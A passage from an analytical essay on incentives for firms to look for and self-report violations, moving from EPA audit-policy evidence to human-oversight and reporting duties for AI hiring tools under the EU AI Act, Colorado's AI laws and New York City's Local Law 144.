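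The figure of five is weaker evidence than it looks. Arlen noticed the same scarcity and took it as a sign that most firms that report themselves are never convicted, in which case they wouldn't appear in sentencing data. But Coffee's larger point holds in the survey example. If the full penalty were $20,000 instead of $100,000, not looking would cost the manager $600. Looking would cost $620 even if she paid nothing for the errors she reported, so no discount for reporting could make looking cheaper.

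Coffee and Arlen disagree less about reporting than their tone suggests. To encourage firms to report their own violations, the reduced penalty has to be well below what a firm expects to pay if it stays silent. A legislature can therefore lower the penalty for firms that report or raise the expected penalty for those that don't. Arlen emphasizes larger discounts, while Coffee emphasizes larger penalties. They disagree more about compliance programs. Arlen would give firms credit for genuine programs, but Coffee would ideally give no credit for any program.

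### What firms reported to the EPA

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited these totals as proof of success. In a 2004 article, Pfaff and Sanchirico examined what the violations were. They coded 137 cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, and compared these violations with more than 20,000 from the EPA's ordinary enforcement in the same years.

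| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Emissions and other violations | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

Many of the disclosed violations came from the telephone company GTE, which admitted that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. GTE had to repay the $52,264 it had gained by not complying, but it avoided a $2.38 million fine based on the seriousness of the violations.

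One reason for the pattern may be that the EPA waives only the gravity component of a fine, which made up 98 percent of GTE's total. A company saves very little by not filing a form, so nearly the whole fine disappears when it confesses. But it can save a lot by not installing pollution equipment, and it has to pay those savings back even if it confesses. If x is the gravity share of the fine and p is the chance of being caught anyway, a firm that already knows of a violation gains by reporting it only if x is greater than 1 − p. With a 30 percent chance of being caught, gravity would have to make up more than 70 percent of the fine.

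Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data can't rule out. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than leaks. Admitting to an emission may also invite a private lawsuit, which a corrected reporting lapse usually doesn't. Or firms may disclose minor violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. No one knows how many firms audited themselves, fixed serious problems and told nobody. Those fixes would be a success for the environment but wouldn't appear in the EPA's figures.

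Later research gives some support to the suspicion about inspectors. In a 2007 study of hazardous waste facilities, the economist Sarah Stafford found that those that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterward. The benefit was smaller for facilities with good compliance records. Frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to disclose, as one would expect if they were doing so to be inspected less.

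Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In 2011 they found that regulators shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed, but that those firms' compliance and environmental performance improved. Because the firms chose to take part, they may have been planning to improve anyway. Short and Toffel's 2010 study of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act suggests that such improvement is less automatic. Facilities followed through on promises to police themselves more often under heavy surveillance, and those with poor records were less likely to follow through.

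Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of self-selection by firms, though the best-known ones concern cartels. In an experiment published in 2012, Maria Bigoni and colleagues had participants in Stockholm and Rome set prices and choose whether to collude. Fines discouraged cartels from forming, and leniency for members who reported discouraged them further, but the cartels that survived became more stable. Participants reported systematically, and prices fell, only when informers received a reward. Because cartel members already know their cartel exists, however, the experiment doesn't test whether leniency leads people to look for violations they don't yet know about.

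### Applying the policy to AI-assisted work

A regulator, a court or a professional body that imposes its own penalties could copy the EPA fairly easily. Judges already go easier on some lawyers who promptly correct an invented citation. But for a house buyer with a ruined roof, the $100,000 is compensation, and cutting it to $24,000 would reward the manager at her expense. When the money belongs to a victim, a higher penalty for not looking is fairer than a discount for looking, and the extra could go to the state.

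The EPA also has inspectors, and discounts depend on the risk that they will find a violation. In the survey example, a buyer traces an unreviewed error 30 percent of the time. If that fell below about 6 percent, no discount would persuade the manager to look, because even complete forgiveness would be worth less than the $500 the review costs. Much AI-assisted work has no equivalent of an EPA inspector, and its victims may never learn that software was involved. Regulators would have to start by sampling the work themselves.

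Checking may at least be cheaper than it was for Occidental. Software can search a year of AI-written reports for the same mistake in an afternoon. If the manager's review cost $50 instead of $500, looking would still be worthwhile with a reduced penalty as high as 29 percent of the full one. But cheap searches also make trivial errors easy to find. A firm could disclose ten thousand misspelled street names, much as GTE disclosed its batteries, and never test whether its roofs were sound. Giving larger discounts for disclosing more serious errors would discourage this.

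The EPA's formula would need two changes. One is to the economic benefit rule, which makes a firm pay back what it saved by breaking the law. If the law required a review of every batch, a manager who skipped four hundred reviews would have saved $200,000. She would owe all of it even if she confessed the same evening, so she would have little reason to confess. Letting firms spend that money on reviewing the old work would remove the problem and might find more errors.

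The policy's exclusion of repeated violations would also cause problems. A person may misread a photograph only once, but an AI system that misreads flat roofs will misread every one until somebody changes the system. A regulator that treated five hundred identical errors as a pattern would deny the discount to the firm that had searched most thoroughly. The regulator would do better to treat errors with one cause as a single disclosure, and to withdraw the discount if the firm kept using the system unchanged.

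## Statutory duties to oversee AI in Europe, Colorado and New York City

The EPA's discounts leave a company free to decide whether to look. A legislature can instead order it to look, and legislatures have tried this in different ways with the European Union's AI Act, a Colorado law on automated decisions, and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software. An employer that scores job applicants with AI and recruits in Paris, Denver and Manhattan would have to deal with all three.

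### What applies in December 2026

For now, only New York City's duties bind this employer. The city has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023.

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending law that delayed them took effect six days before that date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline last updated in October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. By October 2026, only one, on quality management, had appeared.

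Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 73, on reporting incidents, is in a later chapter and so is not postponed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are postponed, so it probably has little practical effect yet.

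Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and in May the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave the January date in *A view from DC*.

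| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer | Selling a high-risk system | Starts December 2027 or later |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Company using the system | Using it | Starts December 2027 or later |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly the developer | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Little effect until the high-risk rules start |
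| Colorado's 2024 act | Both | Discovering discrimination | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Company using the system | A request for human review after a bad outcome | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or employment agency | Giving a tool's output enough weight | In force |

### Building for oversight, then supplying it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer "remain aware" of automation bias. Because the duty comes with selling the system, a developer gains nothing here by staying ignorant. But a system can have a well-designed override that nobody uses.

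Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to deployers, meaning organizations that use AI systems in their own work. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Paris office therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody was watching the scores, because failing to have someone watch them violates Article 26.

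If the office has "reason to consider" that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and alert the developer and the regulator. This wording is closer to constructive knowledge than actual knowledge, so unread complaints could count against the employer.

A weakness of the monitoring duty is that deployers follow the developer's instructions, so the developer largely decides what they look for. If the instructions cover crashes and missing scores but not differences between the results for men and women, the Paris office could follow them faithfully and never learn that its software discriminates. An applicant who sues a year later may also find that the logs are gone, unless another law required the office to keep them longer.

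### When does a company become aware?

Under Article 73, a developer must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that is still investigating can file an incomplete report first.

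Two other duties make it harder for a developer to avoid this deadline by not learning about incidents. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the developer immediately. A developer that stopped monitoring its systems after selling them might never miss an Article 73 deadline, but it would violate Article 72.

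A developer could still gain time by being slow to understand a complaint. EU data protection law has a similar reporting deadline, 72 hours after a company becomes aware of a data breach. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and allow it a short investigation first, which the board expects to be prompt. But if regulators read Article 73 the same way, a developer might leave an alarming email with its customer support team for a few weeks before the deadline starts to run. Under the stricter EU guidance for makers of medical devices, the deadline starts to run when any employee first receives information about a potentially serious incident.

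Article 73 is likely to work worst for harms that are visible only in statistics. Somebody notices when a machine kills a worker, but if hiring software passes 30 percent of men and 18 percent of equally qualified women, each rejected woman sees only her own rejection. Nobody becomes aware of an incident until someone compares the two rates, and a developer can avoid the comparison by not collecting data on applicants' sex, perhaps citing their privacy.

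The Act also directs regulators to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company reported the violation itself. But it does not specify how much self-reporting reduces the fine, and the reduction may be too small to make looking for violations worthwhile.

### Colorado's duty to report discrimination

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required deployers to notify the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their AI systems had caused discrimination. Developers would have had to warn the attorney general and their known customers within 90 days of finding probable discrimination in their own testing or receiving a credible report from a deployer.

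Colorado's legislature required deployers to review each high-risk AI system at least once a year to make sure it wasn't discriminating. If the attorney general sued a deployer that had met this and its other duties under the law, the court would presume that the deployer had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the annual review but still had to report what they discovered. They also had to use reasonable care, but a small firm could avoid having anything to report by never checking.

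The act also offered a defense to companies that discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. They had to prove this and show that they otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks. The defense applied only to suits by the attorney general. An applicant suing under ordinary discrimination law could use the company's findings against it, and the defense would not reduce her damages.

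As a rough example, suppose the Denver office thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its software discriminated last year. If it did, the state could collect $500,000 in penalties and the applicants $500,000 in damages. Without a review, there is a 10 percent chance that the state and the applicants would both find out, so last year's decisions have an expected cost of $20,000. If the office keeps using the software, next year's decisions add another $20,000.

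Suppose a review costs $10,000 and always detects discrimination. The office then fixes the software, notifies the state and uses the defense, so it pays no penalties. If the notice raises the applicants' chance of finding out to 40 percent, the office can expect to pay them $40,000 in damages. Reviewing then costs $50,000 in total, compared with $40,000 for not reviewing. With these invented figures, reviewing is cheaper only if the applicants' chance of finding out stays below 30 percent.

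The act did little to keep that chance low. If the attorney general requested an impact assessment, the act exempted it from Colorado's public records law, but it did not exempt the notice of discrimination. It also excused companies from any duty that would violate an evidentiary privilege. A company might therefore have asked its lawyers to run the review and then argued that it didn't have to report the results, although privilege usually protects legal advice rather than the underlying facts.

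So the defense alone might well have failed to outweigh the reporting duty. The annual review did more to encourage employers to look, because skipping it was a violation. But the act didn't specify how to test for discrimination, so an employer could have chosen a method that was unlikely to find any.

### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the annual review, the duty to report discrimination and the discover-and-cure defense. It still requires notices to the people affected and gives them the right to correct personal data and have a human reconsider a bad outcome. Existing discrimination law still applies, and using an automated tool is no excuse for breaking it. A contract that makes a business partner pay damages for a company's own discrimination is generally void, so the Denver office can't easily make the software's developer pay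 for the office's own failure to check.

The new act defines human review much more carefully than the old one. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained, understand the main factors behind the output, consider the relevant primary evidence and "not default to the system output". Like California's law on insurance denials, this rules out signing in batches. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the draft rules would also require an independent reviewer where feasible. But the duty applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only if the rejected applicant asks for a review, which applicants are unlikely to do unless they suspect a mistake.

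Some of the new wording gives companies more reason to stay ignorant. The 2024 act required developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations of their systems, whereas the 2026 act requires them to disclose only known ones. A developer that never tests whether its software treats women differently now has less to disclose. A company whose component ends up in a covered system without the company's "actual knowledge" isn't a developer under the 2026 act, which gives it a reason not to ask customers what they are building.

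Colorado also changed when a company can earn leniency. If the attorney general thinks a violation is curable, the state must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the violation before suing. The attorney general doesn't have to offer this period to a company that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that never checks the notices it sends can therefore wait for the state to find the mistakes, while one that finds them but fixes them slowly may lose its 60 days. The EPA, by contrast, forgives penalties only if a firm discloses the violation before the government prompts it. Colorado's cure period expires in 2030.

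The attorney general has also said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", as quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber complains that this promise doesn't bind the state. Still, the promise suggests that an employer that has never looked for violations is in less immediate danger than one whose emails show that it knew about them.

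### Whether a human review takes a tool outside the law

The 2026 act covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The October draft rules presume this influence whenever a decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision matched it. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

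Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it applies equally to a recruiter who reads an application carefully and reaches the same conclusion as the software and to one who copies the score. Crenshaw argues that this removes the incentive for human review. That seems overstated, because a recruiter who read the application can produce notes to rebut the presumption, while one who copied the score can't honestly do so.

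California's new privacy rules, which also start on January 1, reward human involvement more directly. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the rules with a real review, or with a fake one that the regulator can't recognize as fake.

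### How New York City employers judge their own tools

Local Law 144 requires an employer to have an independent auditor test a covered hiring tool for bias within the year before using it. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, the women's ratio is 0.6. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least 10 business days before using the tool.

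The law doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool with a ratio of 0.6, but a rejected woman's lawyer could use the published number against the employer. An employer can avoid publishing by concluding that the law doesn't cover its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

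Employers make this judgment themselves and don't have to publish or file it. If the Manhattan office gives the AI score and the interview equal weight, it needs no audit. Colorado's August draft rules, by contrast, include an example of an employer that gives its AI score the same weight as its interviewers' scores and must explain the tool's role to rejected applicants (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026).

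The score's weight in practice may also differ from its weight on paper. A recruiter who sees a score of 31 before an interview may pay less attention to the applicant's answers. The office could find out by comparing its hiring decisions with the scores, but it is safer not to, because a near-perfect match would make it hard to claim that the law doesn't cover the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents during the law's first year. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tools, or decided that their tools weren't covered. An outsider couldn't tell which, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

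Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps the employers with the best tools were the most willing to have them audited. Or an employer with a bad result could have reconsidered whether the law covered its tool, and left the audit unpublished. It isn't possible to tell from the published audits alone which explanation is right.

The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of use without an audit could in theory cost an employer more than $500,000. In practice, employers faced little risk of a fine. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The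 city relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Its complaint line misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

A complaint system works poorly for hiring software. An applicant can complain about a missing notice only if she knows that software scored her, which she would have learned from the notice.

### Blaming the person at the controls

Some critics think human oversight is the wrong thing to require. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and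 killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

An assistant in the Paris office could end up in the same position. If she has to approve 300 scores in a seven-hour day, she has 84 seconds for each. When the discrimination comes to light, her employer can show that it appointed an overseer. The AI Act's fines fall on companies rather than on her, which is an important protection, but her employer can still fire her.

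In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes governments feel safer about adopting flawed algorithms. Green proposes instead that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case.

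Defenders of human oversight can reply that the law can require the conditions for doing it well. Article 26 already requires competence, training, authority and support, and Colorado's definition covers training, authority and access to evidence. Neither sets a minimum time for each decision, but a regulator could limit how many cases one person reviews in a day. Such a limit would help the assistant in Paris considerably and make it harder for an employer to appoint someone who is too busy to find problems.

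But time, training and authority may not be enough. False AI findings swayed radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' X-ray experiment, even though radiologists have years of training and full authority to disagree with software. Green's demand for evidence addresses this problem better than another hour of training, because an employer can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes before it relies on those reviewers.

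Even an excellent reviewer who reads one application at a time may agree with every rejection and never notice that the software passes 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women. Adding up the results is the employer's job, and Colorado's annual review would have made many employers do it.
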